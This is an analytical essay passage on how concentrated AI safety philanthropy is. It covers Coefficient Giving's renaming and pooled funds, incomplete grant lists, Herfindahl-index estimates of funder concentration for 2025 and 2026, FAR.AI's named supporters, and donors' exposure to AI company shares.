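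Secrecy about grants also makes it harder to find a manager's mistakes. When Longview advertised its private funds, a commenter declined to endorse the Digital Sentience Fund, which supports work on whether AI systems could have morally important experiences. The fund's manager defended his priorities, and the critic later conceded not knowing of any great opportunities the manager had missed. But they were debating what the fund would probably support. A list of grants would have let them debate what he had actually funded.

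Because the Alignment Project's advisers and grantees are public, outsiders can spot possible conflicts of interest and ask about them. For example, Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, sits on the project's advisory board and founded LawZero, one of its grantees. Neither the government nor the Institute says that he took part in judging LawZero's application, and the project may have handled the conflict properly. The Frontier AI Fund could have similar overlaps that only its donors and staff know about.

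Some pooled funds name their donors. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* quotes staff from the Hewlett Foundation and the Omidyar Group on why they take part. This shows that donors can pool money and still be accountable for it, but the example may not persuade a private individual, because large foundations have press officers and are used to criticism.

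A fund can avoid much of the conflict by deciding separately whether to disclose grants, names and shares. Longview's argument for confidential projects is a good reason to withhold some grantees' names, perhaps for a year or two, but a weak reason to withhold the total raised or the largest donor's percentage, since neither would expose a project. Publishing the percentage might let people guess who the donor is, because few people give on that scale, but most donors could accept that risk more easily than having their names published.

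A pooled fund could help a grantee check its dependence on one donor, without naming any donors, by disclosing the maximum share of the fund that any donor supplies. Suppose Larkspur has a $2 million budget and a 50% limit on Good Ventures' share. It gets $800,000 directly from Good Ventures, $600,000 from a pooled fund and $600,000 from donors it knows to be independent. If the fund discloses nothing, Good Ventures could be supplying anywhere from 40% to 70% of the budget, so Larkspur's director can't rule out being over the limit. If the fund confirms that no donor supplies more than 30% of its money, Good Ventures' possible contribution through the fund falls to $180,000. Its share of Larkspur's budget is then at most 49%, which is within the limit.

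## Open Philanthropy's change of name and of what it publishes

On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving and turned all its programs, including the one on AI, into pooled funds that other donors can join. It also replaced its single grants database with a separate list for each fund. The name change did not itself move any money, but it may have changed how many donors outsiders think are behind a grant. If other donors join the funds, the money could come from more sources.

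### How the new name came about

The review began in the summer of 2024, when Open Philanthropy's first director of communications arrived and made its public image a priority. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the director recalled that many outsiders saw the organization as synonymous with Good Ventures, and called this a fair assumption given its history but "not quite true anymore". By early 2025, working with other philanthropists had become a core part of the organization's job.

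The old name also led people to confuse Open Philanthropy with other organizations. Coefficient Giving wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that its staff had met journalists who thought they were part of OpenAI and potential grantees who thought they came from the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropic network. Either mistake could hurt a policy group it funded, because a conservative legislator might dismiss a report that Soros seemed to have paid for, and a regulator might dismiss one that seemed to come from an AI company. The confusion with OpenAI had some basis, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when it was a little-known nonprofit laboratory.

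In February 2025, Open Philanthropy's leadership team debated whether to rename the organization or just refresh its website. They decided to look for a new name and keep the old one if they found nothing they loved. A naming agency, A Hundred Monkeys, proposed Coefficient Giving. In mathematics, a coefficient multiplies whatever it stands next to. "Co" was also meant to suggest collaboration and "efficient" to suggest cost-effectiveness.

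This is the organization's own account, so it naturally presents the decision favourably. But it fits what Moskovitz and Good Ventures had been saying since mid-2024 about wanting more funders, and one of the reasons the organization gives is unflattering. "Open" had partly stood for an unusual level of transparency that staff no longer tried to maintain.

Readers on the forum mostly discussed how the name sounded. Several found it nerdy or clunky, one complained that effective altruist organizations change their names far too often, and a few promoted "CoGi" as a nickname. In the press release from Coefficient Giving (2025), Bill Gates praised the change because it could bring other donors into neglected areas. His foundation had earlier won money from Open Philanthropy to make its own grants, so he wasn't impartial.

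Open Philanthropy did little that looks like an attempt to hide its change of name to Coefficient Giving. It announced the old and new names together and added a note to at least some older articles saying they were published under the former name. If a grantee thanked Open Philanthropy in a 2024 report and Coefficient Giving in a 2026 report, a legislator's aide reading both quickly might still count two funders. Grantees can prevent this by giving both names for a few years.

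### From programs to funds

Before the change, programs such as the one on AI were internal divisions that mostly spent Good Ventures' money. Each program is now a fund with its own web page, which lists the donors who agree to be named. Donors can pay into one fund without supporting the others, which gives them some say over how much each cause receives, though staff still choose the grantees. Staff accept that this may move the overall split between causes away from what they consider ideal.

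Coefficient Giving kept its mission and its method of choosing causes after the change of name. The team that trains and recruits people for work on catastrophic risks kept its members and tasks, although two funds now share its grants. Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* lists both Tuna and Moskovitz on the board. Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its giving, and in March 2026 Berger described it as Coefficient Giving's richest partner and said it was eager to accelerate.

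Outside donors are easiest to find in causes other than AI safety. Coefficient Giving presented two pooled funds as models: the Lead Exposure Action Fund, with more than $125 million from twelve partners, and the Abundance & Growth Fund, with $120 million for economic growth and scientific progress. According to the press release *Coefficient Giving Launches $200 Million*, a newer fund for vaccines against the bacterium Strep A had just over $140 million at its launch in 2026. Besides Good Ventures, its named donors included Lucy Southworth and Adam and Abigail Winkel.

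The launch announcements for the AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI, named no outside donor. The organization's September 2026 account of its plan to commit more than $1 billion to AI work that year also named none. None of these sources shows that anyone besides Good Ventures pays into the fund, but some donors may have joined without agreeing to be named, so Good Ventures may not be the only donor.

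A list of names would not show how much each donor gave, either. Publishing the share of each fund that came from its largest donor would be more informative, and Good Ventures would lose little privacy because it is already known to be the main donor.

### Pooling money for AI policy

In its October 2025 appeal, Coefficient Giving explained why it usually advised AI safety donors instead of pooling their money. Less than seven weeks later, Berger wrote that each of the new funds, including the AI fund, "will seek to pool capital from multiple donors".

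The two statements can be reconciled. Berger's essay also says that Coefficient Giving still offers custom lists of grants, both for donors who want to make their own decisions and for areas where it thinks diversifying funding is especially important. AI policy is clearly one of those areas. Coefficient Giving has also kept investing in its advisory work. In October 2026 it announced a managing director to oversee the expansion of that work, according to Manifund. Most likely, donors can now choose either the pool or a custom list, and staff would steer a donor with a useful political identity away from the pool.

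They would have good reason to. Suppose the fund holds $1 billion from Good Ventures and $50 million from others, including $1 million from the Texas oilman in the earlier example. If it gives Larkspur $1 million and every grant has the same mix, about $952,000 of that comes from Good Ventures and about $950 from the oilman. Larkspur's page lists Coefficient Giving, so a Republican senator's aide never learns that a conservative contributed, and Larkspur is nearly as dependent on Good Ventures as if he had given nothing. If he had given the $1 million directly to Larkspur, its page would have listed him and it would have depended less on Good Ventures.

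Pooling does less harm in technical research, where the donor's identity matters less, as it did for the lead fund. One donor had independently decided to work on lead and suggested the pool, and philanthropy had previously given the field only $10 million to $15 million a year. The fund's success is therefore decent evidence that pooling could work for AI research, but weak evidence that it would help a think tank in Washington.

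The AI fund supports both technical and policy work. The launch announcements didn't explain whether donors could restrict their gifts to technical work, or whether policy grants would draw on the pool. A simple rule would be to pay for technical work from the pool and have donors fund policy groups under their own names.

The new name may also mislead outsiders about who funds AI grants. When an AI group's website listed "Open Philanthropy" as a funder, readers who assumed the money came from Good Ventures were nearly always right. That is still the safer assumption when an AI group lists "Coefficient Giving", even though the organization works with many donors. Donors other than Good Ventures provided roughly a fifth of its 2025 funding, but most of that money went to global health.

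The first few donors to join the fund will barely change Good Ventures' share and will have no say in individual grants, so they have little reason to join for the sake of diversity. They may still join because they trust the staff and want to save time, as Anna McKelvey does. She and her husband, who co-founded the payments company Square, helped pay for the work on lead exposure. She told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that giving through shared funds spares them from competing for staff or repeating work others have already done. Her reasoning applies equally well to AI, but donors who follow it rely on Coefficient Giving's judgement, so their joining would not spread grant decisions among more people.

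### What the public grant lists leave out

When the founders chose the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts and wrote candidly about the possible downsides of new hires. In its account of the renaming, the organization says that this kind of "radical transparency didn't scale well" as it grew.

This is easy to believe, because notes must go back to the expert for approval, and an expert who expects to see them online may say less. Coefficient Giving has also been trying to make decisions faster. In its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work explained that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Staff approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute 12 days after their first conversation.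 Writing a long public essay on each grant would slow these decisions.

But the argument doesn't justify an incomplete list of grants. Entering a grantee's name, the amount and the date takes minutes, and an outsider needs these facts to work out how much of a field one funder supports.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, used to offer one database of the grants and investments it had recommended, with its principles for deciding what to include. Each fund now has its own list of "featured" grants, which suggests that the lists are selective. Calculating a total for AI safety requires combining at least two lists, because some of the relevant work now falls under the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. That fund also supports effective altruism groups and work that covers several risks, so including all of its grants would overstate the total. When staff explained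 the AI fund's current name, they argued that some of the best opportunities may lie in helping the world realise AI's benefits, so that fund may also include projects that aren't about safety.

Manifund compared the lists with the organization's statements.

| Year | Listed by the AI fund | Listed by the catastrophic risks fund | Coefficient Giving's own figure for technical AI safety, security and field-building |
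|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $324.3 million | $85.0 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | $240.6 million by mid-October | $46.3 million by mid-October | More than $1 billion expected for the year |

The AI fund's list for 2025 is $27 million short of the stated total, but field-building grants listed by the catastrophic risks fund may account for the difference. The gap is much larger for 2026. Coefficient Giving said it committed $352 million in August alone, more than the two funds together had listed for the first nine and a half months of the year.

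Manifund identified three of the missing grants: the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute, more than $70 million over two years for the laboratory Redwood Research, and $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Together they total more than $240 million, about as much as the AI fund's whole list for 2026. Resolution's grant is the largest Coefficient Giving has made for AI safety, and it was still missing months after the announcement in July.

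Delay probably explains much of the gap. Staff were still adding grants from earlier months in October 2026. The catastrophic risks fund's total for 2025 had also fallen from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in two weeks, apparently because somebody changed the date or category of some grants. A funder can also commit to a grant before it signs the contract and pays. Coefficient Giving is unlikely to have been hiding the three grants, since it described all of them in a public post.

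Still, the error is large, and a journalist who adds up the lists will understate how much the field relies on Coefficient Giving, its main donor, even though a web search would find each missing grant. Many people who study the field's funding will start with these lists, as Manifund did for its estimate of 2025 giving. Coefficient Giving is a limited liability company with affiliated nonprofits, and such companies don't file the public returns required of charities, so outsiders depend heavily on what it decides to publish.

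The size of the new grants also affects how much recipients depend on Coefficient Giving. Redwood's grant is worth at least $35 million a year. To keep Coefficient Giving's share to half its budget or less, Redwood would need to raise at least as much elsewhere, and $35 million is roughly what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its grantees in 2025. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, got $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving had given it over the previous four. Coefficient Giving's staff have encouraged their strongest grantees to propose bigger budgets, which may well be the right response if powerful AI is close. But unless other donors increase their giving as quickly, each of these grants makes its recipient rely more on Coefficient Giving, even though the funder's new name emphasizes its many partners.

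Some smaller grants no longer appear in the lists. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed its program for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, a training organization, with a grant to support it. Manifund reports that BlueDot had already received $25.6 million in general support from Coefficient Giving. BlueDot's staff now choose the recipients, and BlueDot publishes running totals for its two main grant programs. A researcher who wins $20,000 from BlueDot will probably thank BlueDot, and someone tracing the source of her money would also have to check who funds BlueDot.

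### Giving away shares in AI companies

A funder that pays for AI policy work and also owns part of an AI company can expect people to question whether its grants serve its financial interests. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and by mid-November 2025 the couple's stake was worth an estimated $500 million, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. They had moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna said they wanted to put any significant return back into philanthropy and to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest.

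After the move, the couple could not profit personally from those shares. But if Anthropic's value doubled, the vehicle would have twice as much to give away, perhaps to causes they favour. A critic could still argue that their philanthropy gained from rules that suited Anthropic.

The October 2026 policy goes further, because the shares will normally go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving expects to make several such investments in the coming years, although grants will remain its main tool.

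Suppose Good Ventures invests $20 million in a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, and the shares triple in value. The $60 million would go back into the couple's philanthropy under the earlier arrangement for Anthropic, but would buy mosquito nets under the new policy. If Larkspur then used a Good Ventures grant to campaign for compulsory monitoring, a critic could no longer say that Good Ventures would keep the gain.

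The separation is weaker than it looks because Good Ventures already gives the malaria charity a great deal. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced $212 million of Good Ventures' money for the charity's nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as part of a $276 million grant with GiveWell. If Good Ventures planned to give another $200 million, and the charity raised $60 million by selling the shares, Good Ventures could cut its gift to $140 million. The charity would still have $200 million, and Good Ventures would have $60 million more for other causes, as if it had sold the shares itself.

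This could happen without bad faith, because a grantmaker that cares about cost-effectiveness normally asks how much money a charity already has before deciding how much more to give. Coefficient Giving could avoid the problem by ignoring the shares when it sets its malaria grants, but outsiders would find that hard to verify. It could also donate the shares to a charity that it doesn't otherwise fund, which would be easier to verify but would send the proceeds to a charity that Coefficient Giving's staff think does less good.

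Giving up the shares also does not change what the grantmakers believe. If they backed the monitoring company because they think its product makes AI safer, they will probably favour rules that encourage people to buy it. That is not improper, but the company would benefit from the policy grants, and a competitor might reasonably complain. Coefficient Giving could respond by listing its investments next to its policy grants, so that readers could check for overlap.

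As Manifund describes it, the policy also does not apply to the fortunes of the donors whom Coefficient Giving advises. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls the organization a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of two main vehicles for new giving from AI wealth. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimates that those pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion, nearly four times Moskovitz's estimated fortune, if the company went public at its February 2026 valuation. One of the executives, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic.

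A tenth of that money would be $3.8 billion, more than three times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to its main AI work in 2026. If that much went through the organization, Good Ventures' share would fall sharply, and the fund pages could truthfully list many new donors. But how much those donors could give would rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. A policy group that took their money would also be relying on people with a far larger stake in AI regulation than the one Coefficient Giving had given away.

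## How concentrated the money is when measured three ways

Coefficient Giving probably supplied about 72% of AI safety funding in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026, although its spending is more than doubling. Both percentages come from the November 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin, which lists thirteen funders, and are based on which organisation announced each grant. Concentration can also be measured by whose money it was or by who chose the grantee, but there is much less public information about either.

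### The field's money in 2025 and 2026

A dash means that Manifund gives no figure. The shares are calculated from its dollar amounts.

| Funder | 2025 | Share of 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 72.2% | $1 billion | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250 million | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 10.6% | $200 million | 10.8% |
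| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5.3% | $100 million | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | — | — | $100 million | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6.2% | $64 million | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $45 million | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | 2.6% | $40 million | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 1.8% | $20 million | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | 0% | $11 million | 0.6% |
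| GTR AI Safety Fund | — | — | $10 million | 0.5% |
| Manifund | $6 million | 1.1% | $8 million | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2 million | 0.2% | $4 million | 0.2% |
| Total | $566 million | 100% | $1.85 billion | 100% |

Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that funds work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. The German technology investor Jan Beckers started the GTR AI Safety Fund in September 2026 with a commitment of €50 million over three to seven years.

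Coefficient Giving's share fell because the other funders' combined giving grew even faster, from $157 million to $852 million. But a grantee that fears losing its main donor has to worry about dollars as well as shares. If Coefficient Giving had left the field in 2025, the other funders would have had to more than triple their giving to replace it, which would have taken another $409 million. In 2026 they would only have to slightly more than double their giving, but that would take another $1 billion.

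Many of these figures are best guesses. Manifund forecast in an earlier edition of its bulletin that Longview would give $350 million in 2026, but the current figure is Longview's old target of $200 million. The $40 million estimate for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is based on private communications, and Manifund's own grants database puts the fund's 2026 giving at $25 million.

Some money is also counted twice. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.77 million of grants through its Manifund account in the first ten months of 2026, or 39% of all the money that moved through Manifund in that period. BlueDot Impact regrants money too, and more than a third of the $71 million it has raised came from Coefficient Giving. These overlaps are too small to change the overall conclusion.

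The $1 billion for Coefficient Giving matters far more. Manifund's profile describes it as an allocation to catastrophic risks, which would include work on pandemics, while Coefficient Giving has described a similar sum as its commitments to AI work. The figure is also a forecast of commitments, whereas the $409 million for 2025 is a sum of published grants. Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million for 2025 would put its share that year at 69%, which would make the fall to 54% slightly smaller.

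The published lists could also understate spending. A commenter on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* thought Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Staff have since added some back-dated grants, so the gap may have narrowed.

Blank rows in the table also exaggerate the fall. Astralis raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, but Manifund has no figure for 2025 alone. If Astralis deployed $20 million of that in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share that year was closer to 70%. The table also omits the Future of Life Institute, which lists $7.08 million of grants for 2025.

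### What the Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds

The largest funder's share doesn't reveal whether the rest of the money comes from one rival or fifty small donors. Economists who study competition use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one funder's share of the total, written as a fraction. The index is 1 if a single funder supplies all the money and 1/n if n funders give equal amounts. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. A funder with half the money adds 0.25 to the index, while ten funders with 5% each add only 0.025 in total.

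For 2025 the index is 0.722² + 0.106² + 0.062² + 0.053² and so on, which comes to 0.54. Coefficient Giving alone contributes 0.52 of that. For 2026 the index is 0.33, of which Coefficient Giving contributes 0.29.

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. By that measure, the field had the equivalent of 1.8 equal funders in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 0.18, which is equivalent to fewer than about five and a half equal firms. That threshold has no legal or practical force for donors, who aren't sellers, but it gives some sense of how far AI safety funding is from being spread out.

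The 2026 result depends heavily on a few uncertain entries. Each row below changes one of them and leaves everything else as it was.

| Assumption for 2026 | Coefficient Giving's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's figures | 54% | 0.33 |
| Longview gives $350 million | 50% | 0.30 |
| $200 million of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion goes to risks other than AI | 48% | 0.28 |
| The OpenAI Foundation gives nothing to AI safety | 62% | 0.42 |

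The field is less concentrated than it was in 2025 in every row, so the direction of the change is fairly safe. The size of the change is uncertain because the OpenAI Foundation accounts for almost half of the drop in Coefficient Giving's share, and as of 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants behind Manifund's estimate.

### Counting by source

Measuring concentration by source means attributing Dustin Moskovitz's money to him, whichever fund or round it went through. This makes almost no difference to the 2025 figures, because he had not yet joined the shared rounds. In 2026 he gave or planned to give about $34 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and the first round of Lightcone Commons.

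Adding that $34 million to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion raises his and Cari Tuna's share of the field's funding from 54% to 56%, and the index from 0.33 to 0.35. If Coefficient Giving had already counted the $34 million in that $1 billion, the field's total would be smaller and the couple's share would be 55%.

This assumes that all of Coefficient Giving's AI money comes from the couple, which is probably wrong. If other donors supplied just $34 million, or 3.4% of the $1 billion, that would offset everything Moskovitz gave through the shared rounds. If other donors supplied 10%, the couple's share of the field would be about 50%, and at 20% it would be 45%.

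So the best-documented correction turns out to be a small one, and Good Ventures' undisclosed share of Coefficient Giving's AI grants matters more.

The other big unknown is how much money, if any, the couple gives to pools with undisclosed donors. Each $18.5 million would add one percentage point to their share in 2026. Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund together account for $240 million of the 2026 total, so a modest contribution from Good Ventures to either could affect the couple's share more than the money in Lightcone Commons, though there is no evidence of one.

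### Counting by selection

When the money is grouped by who chooses the grants, Moskovitz's $34 million moves to the shared rounds, because evaluators outside Coefficient Giving helped pick the recipients. Coefficient Giving's share then returns to 54%.

But its staff also recommend grants that other donors pay for under their own names. Its 2024 estimate put those donors' total AI giving at more than $50 million, and there is no similar estimate for 2025 or 2026. If its staff in effect chose $50 million of other donors' gifts in each of those years, and none of that money appears elsewhere in Manifund's table, they would have selected 74% of the money in 2025 and 55% in 2026.

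| Level | Largest share, 2025 | Largest share, 2026 | Index, 2025 | Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 72% | 54% | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Source, if Good Ventures supplies all of Coefficient Giving's AI money | 72% | 56% | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Selection, leaving out advised gifts | 72% | 54% | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Selection, with $50 million of advised gifts each year | 74% | 55% | 0.57 | 0.34 |

On the documented amounts, concentration fell 18 points by name and 16 points by source. Concentration by selection fell about as much as concentration by name, slightly more if advised giving stayed at $50 million and slightly less if it grew as fast as Coefficient Giving's own spending. The inputs are too rough for these differences to be reliable, but the numbers do support the conclusion that all three measures fell together. If Moskovitz had merely sent his money through more organisations, concentration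 by name would have fallen while concentration by source stayed near 72%.

The index also treats each organisation as a single decision-maker, which hides differences in staffing. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI, or about $13 million per person in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people on its AI resilience team, or more than $80 million per person. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has about one full-time employee for $40 million. These comparisons are crude, because outside experts may help and a large staff can still follow one strategy. But a grantmaker with 75 colleagues has people close by who can challenge their judgment.

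People also move between funders or work for several at once. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. His new employer can benefit from what he knows, but applicants he turned down at Schmidt Sciences may find him assessing them again.

Funding decisions are spread among the most people in the programmes with the least money. Manifund gives individual experts their own budgets of at least $100,000, and each can make small grants without anyone else's agreement. According to *Manifund 2025 Regrants*, Manifund had raised $2.25 million for these budgets when it announced the year's programme, or 0.4% of the field's 2025 total. The donor Anton Makiievskyi gave $1 million for the first round of grantmaking.ai, a public database of projects seeking money. The round attracted 581 applications and funded 33 of them, although reviewers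 had endorsed 91. A shortage of money clearly limited this round, though it may not limit the largest funders.

New money may not change this much. *We're building grantmaking.ai* predicted that Coefficient Giving, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund would absorb much of the capital coming into the field, because they are well suited to making large grants and to funding groups they already know. The prediction comes from people building an alternative, but it's reasonable, because a new donor with $50 million to give will usually want an organisation that can handle that much. If the prediction is right, concentration by source will fall faster than concentration by selection.

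### FAR.AI's five named supporters

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, is a good test of what a list of funders reveals. In January 2026, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced that the group had received commitments of over $30 million during 2025 from "a diverse group of leading organizations". It said that diversified funding would help FAR.AI stay independent and survive changes in the funding environment. It named five principal supporters but didn't say how much each gave.

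One of the five, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is a think tank at Georgetown University that policymakers know for its research on AI and national security. Its money came largely from Coefficient Giving, though it looks like a different kind of backer.

Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch CSET in January 2019, later added $8 million, and then added another $38.92 million over three years. Those grants total $101.9 million, which is consistent with CSET's announcement that Open Philanthropy was its main funder and that its total funds for 2019 to 2025 were more than $100 million.

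CSET's *Funding Policy* sorts its donors into bands, with Open Philanthropy alone in the top one, at $10 million or more. Six donors gave between $1 million and $10 million, including the Hewlett Foundation, Google.org and the Musk Foundation, and 23 gave less. Together, these 29 donors gave between $7.9 million, if each gave the minimum for its band, and about $66 million, if each gave the maximum. Open Philanthropy's share of the combined total would be between 61% and 93%, assuming that the bands cover CSET's whole history and that the $101.9 million includes all of Open Philanthropy's gifts.

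This range applies to CSET as a whole, and its grant to FAR.AI could have come from a fund that isn't typical of the whole. CSET does most of its research in-house but has a programme that funds outside technical teams. CSET's *Foundational Research Grants* lists the Center for AI Safety and researchers at Stanford, Princeton and New York University among the grantees. It doesn't mention FAR.AI or identify who pays for the programme. FAR.AI's grant probably came from this programme, and most of the money probably came originally from Good Ventures, but neither link is documented.

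Even so, CSET's staff decide whom to fund, and they may care more than Coefficient Giving does about whether a project is useful to national security officials. Their independence has limits, since Helen Toner, who directs the grant programme, worked at Open Philanthropy before she joined CSET.

| Supporter that FAR.AI named | Where that supporter's money comes from | Public record of the grant to FAR.AI |
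|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Good Ventures | $6.65 million over two years for events and field-building |
| CSET | Probably 61–93% Open Philanthropy | No amount |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn alone in 2025 | $919,000 |
| AI Safety Fund | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and other foundations | One of 11 grants that shared more than $5 million |
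| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | No amount |

The $6.65 million figure comes from Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum recorded the AI Safety Fund's grant and described FAR.AI's project as measuring a "Safety-Adversary Gap" in language models. The two grants with known amounts account for only a quarter of the $30 million.

The funders on the list overlap. Tallinn is behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund and helped pay for the AI Safety Fund. Schmidt Sciences is listed under its own name and also paid into the AI Safety Fund. Both have also given to CSET. But tracing the money back also adds sources that FAR.AI's announcement didn't name, such as the four AI companies, so a full count of FAR.AI's original donors would be higher than five.

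The count is a poor measure of dependence, though, because some of these grants were probably small. The AI Safety Fund's 11 grants averaged around $460,000, and the 27 projects that Schmidt Sciences funded in its first AI safety programme averaged around $370,000. If FAR.AI's grants were average-sized, those two supporters and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave less than $2 million, under 6% of the total. The other $28 million would have come from Coefficient Giving, CSET and supporters that FAR.AI didn't name.

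Based on the amounts that are public, anywhere from about 22% to well over 90% of the $30 million could have come from Good Ventures originally. According to FAR.AI's page *Grantmaking*, a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy pays for FAR.AI's own grants to academics and independent researchers. If FAR.AI counted that grant in its 2025 total, the minimum rises to 62%.

For example, Nicholas Tomlin at the University of California, Berkeley, received money to study how to explain the decisions of AI systems that outperform people at games such as chess. He may list only FAR.AI as his funder.

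FAR.AI's list of supporters doesn't show how much of its budget came from the companies behind the AI Safety Fund. This hardly matters for FAR.AI's technical research, but it will matter more as the group expands. FAR.AI plans a technical governance team that will work with officials in Britain, the United States and the European Union on ways to verify AI developers' safety claims. An official weighing the team's advice would want to know whether those companies supplied 1% of FAR.AI's budget or 20%.

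### Fortunes that depend on AI companies

The wealth of unrelated donors with different advisers can still rise and fall together if they invest in the same companies. In May 2021, Anthropic announced a $124 million funding round led by Tallinn. The other investors it named included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic). All four are among the donors behind the table's largest and oldest entries.

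Combined funding from these four made up about 85% of the field's total in 2025 and will make up about 65% in 2026. Including the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, raises the 2026 figure to 78%.

The 78% figure doesn't measure how much AI safety funding depends on the price of AI shares. Moskovitz and Tuna could lose their entire Anthropic stake and keep giving, since it was only around a twentieth of his estimated wealth in late 2025. Tallinn, reportedly one of the company's largest shareholders, may be much more exposed. Schmidt and Macroscopic invested in 2021, but that doesn't show how much either still holds. Macroscopic makes for-profit investments in the areas it funds and expects to more than triple its AI safety giving in 2026, but any link between that growth and Anthropic's value is a guess.

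The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case of dependence on one company. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience team. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, and Manifund extrapolated its $250 million figure for the year from those grants and the foundation's broader plans. The resilience work covers biological and cyber threats, AI's effects on young people, and model safety, so some of the money may go to projects that the other funders wouldn't call AI safety.

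By late September, the foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to Manifund's summary of reporting in Inside Philanthropy. The difference matters to anyone hoping that this money will replace Good Ventures' funding, because grantees can't hire people with money they haven't received. AI safety groups also can't apply for the money, because the foundation has no application route for such work.

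Much less is known about what Anthropic's staff give. Manifund's table has no row for them, and no public total seems to exist. Some of their gifts may already be counted in the figures for Longview or Manifund, or may reach grantees on Coefficient Giving's advice. The co-founders' pledges are public. If they gave away 5% of the estimated $37.8 billion each year, that would be $1.9 billion, slightly more than Manifund expects all the funders in its table to spend in total in 2026. They will surely give a large part of it to causes other than AI safety.

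If the seven co-founders gave a combined $500 million to AI safety in one year, split equally, and everyone else gave what Manifund expects for 2026, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 43%. The index would fall to 0.21 if the co-founders were counted as seven donors, but only to 0.25 if their wealth were counted as a single fortune.

The lower figure can badly mislead a grantee trying to survive. Suppose a group can stay open as long as it keeps one of its three main donors, and each donor has a 20% chance of stopping next year. The chance of losing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%, if they decide for unrelated reasons, but 20% if all three would stop only because the same company's shares collapsed. The group's funders page and its index would be identical in both cases. Something similar happened in the field when FTX collapsed.

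A decent counterargument is that AI safety work may be most valuable when AI companies are growing fast, which is when donors who hold shares in them have the most to give. Donors whose wealth comes from unrelated industries offer no such hedge. The argument is weaker if shares fall for a reason that makes safety work more urgent, such as a serious accident. Grantees can protect themselves by asking for several years' funding in advance, and donors can help by selling some of their shares before they promise to give the proceeds away.

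Financial exposure is also easier to fix than the conflict over policy. A donor who sells Anthropic shares and puts the cash into a foundation no longer has to cut grants when the share price falls. But if she works at Anthropic, or most of her friends do, a think tank that wants to recommend strict rules for the company may still hesitate. Good Ventures would then have been the less awkward funder, at least for that report.

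This problem varies among the new donors. Someone who made her money at OpenAI might willingly fund criticism of Anthropic, and vice versa, so a group funded by both kinds of donor could be freer than a group funded by only one. But both kinds share an interest in some questions, such as whether governments should limit the size of training runs at all. On those questions, a policy group would benefit more from donors like those of Astralis, whose rules exclude employees of major AI companies, or from a European investor like Beckers, provided his portfolio doesn't depend on the same companies. Together, Astralis and Beckers's fund account for about 6% of the money expected in 2026.

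## How critics and audiences respond

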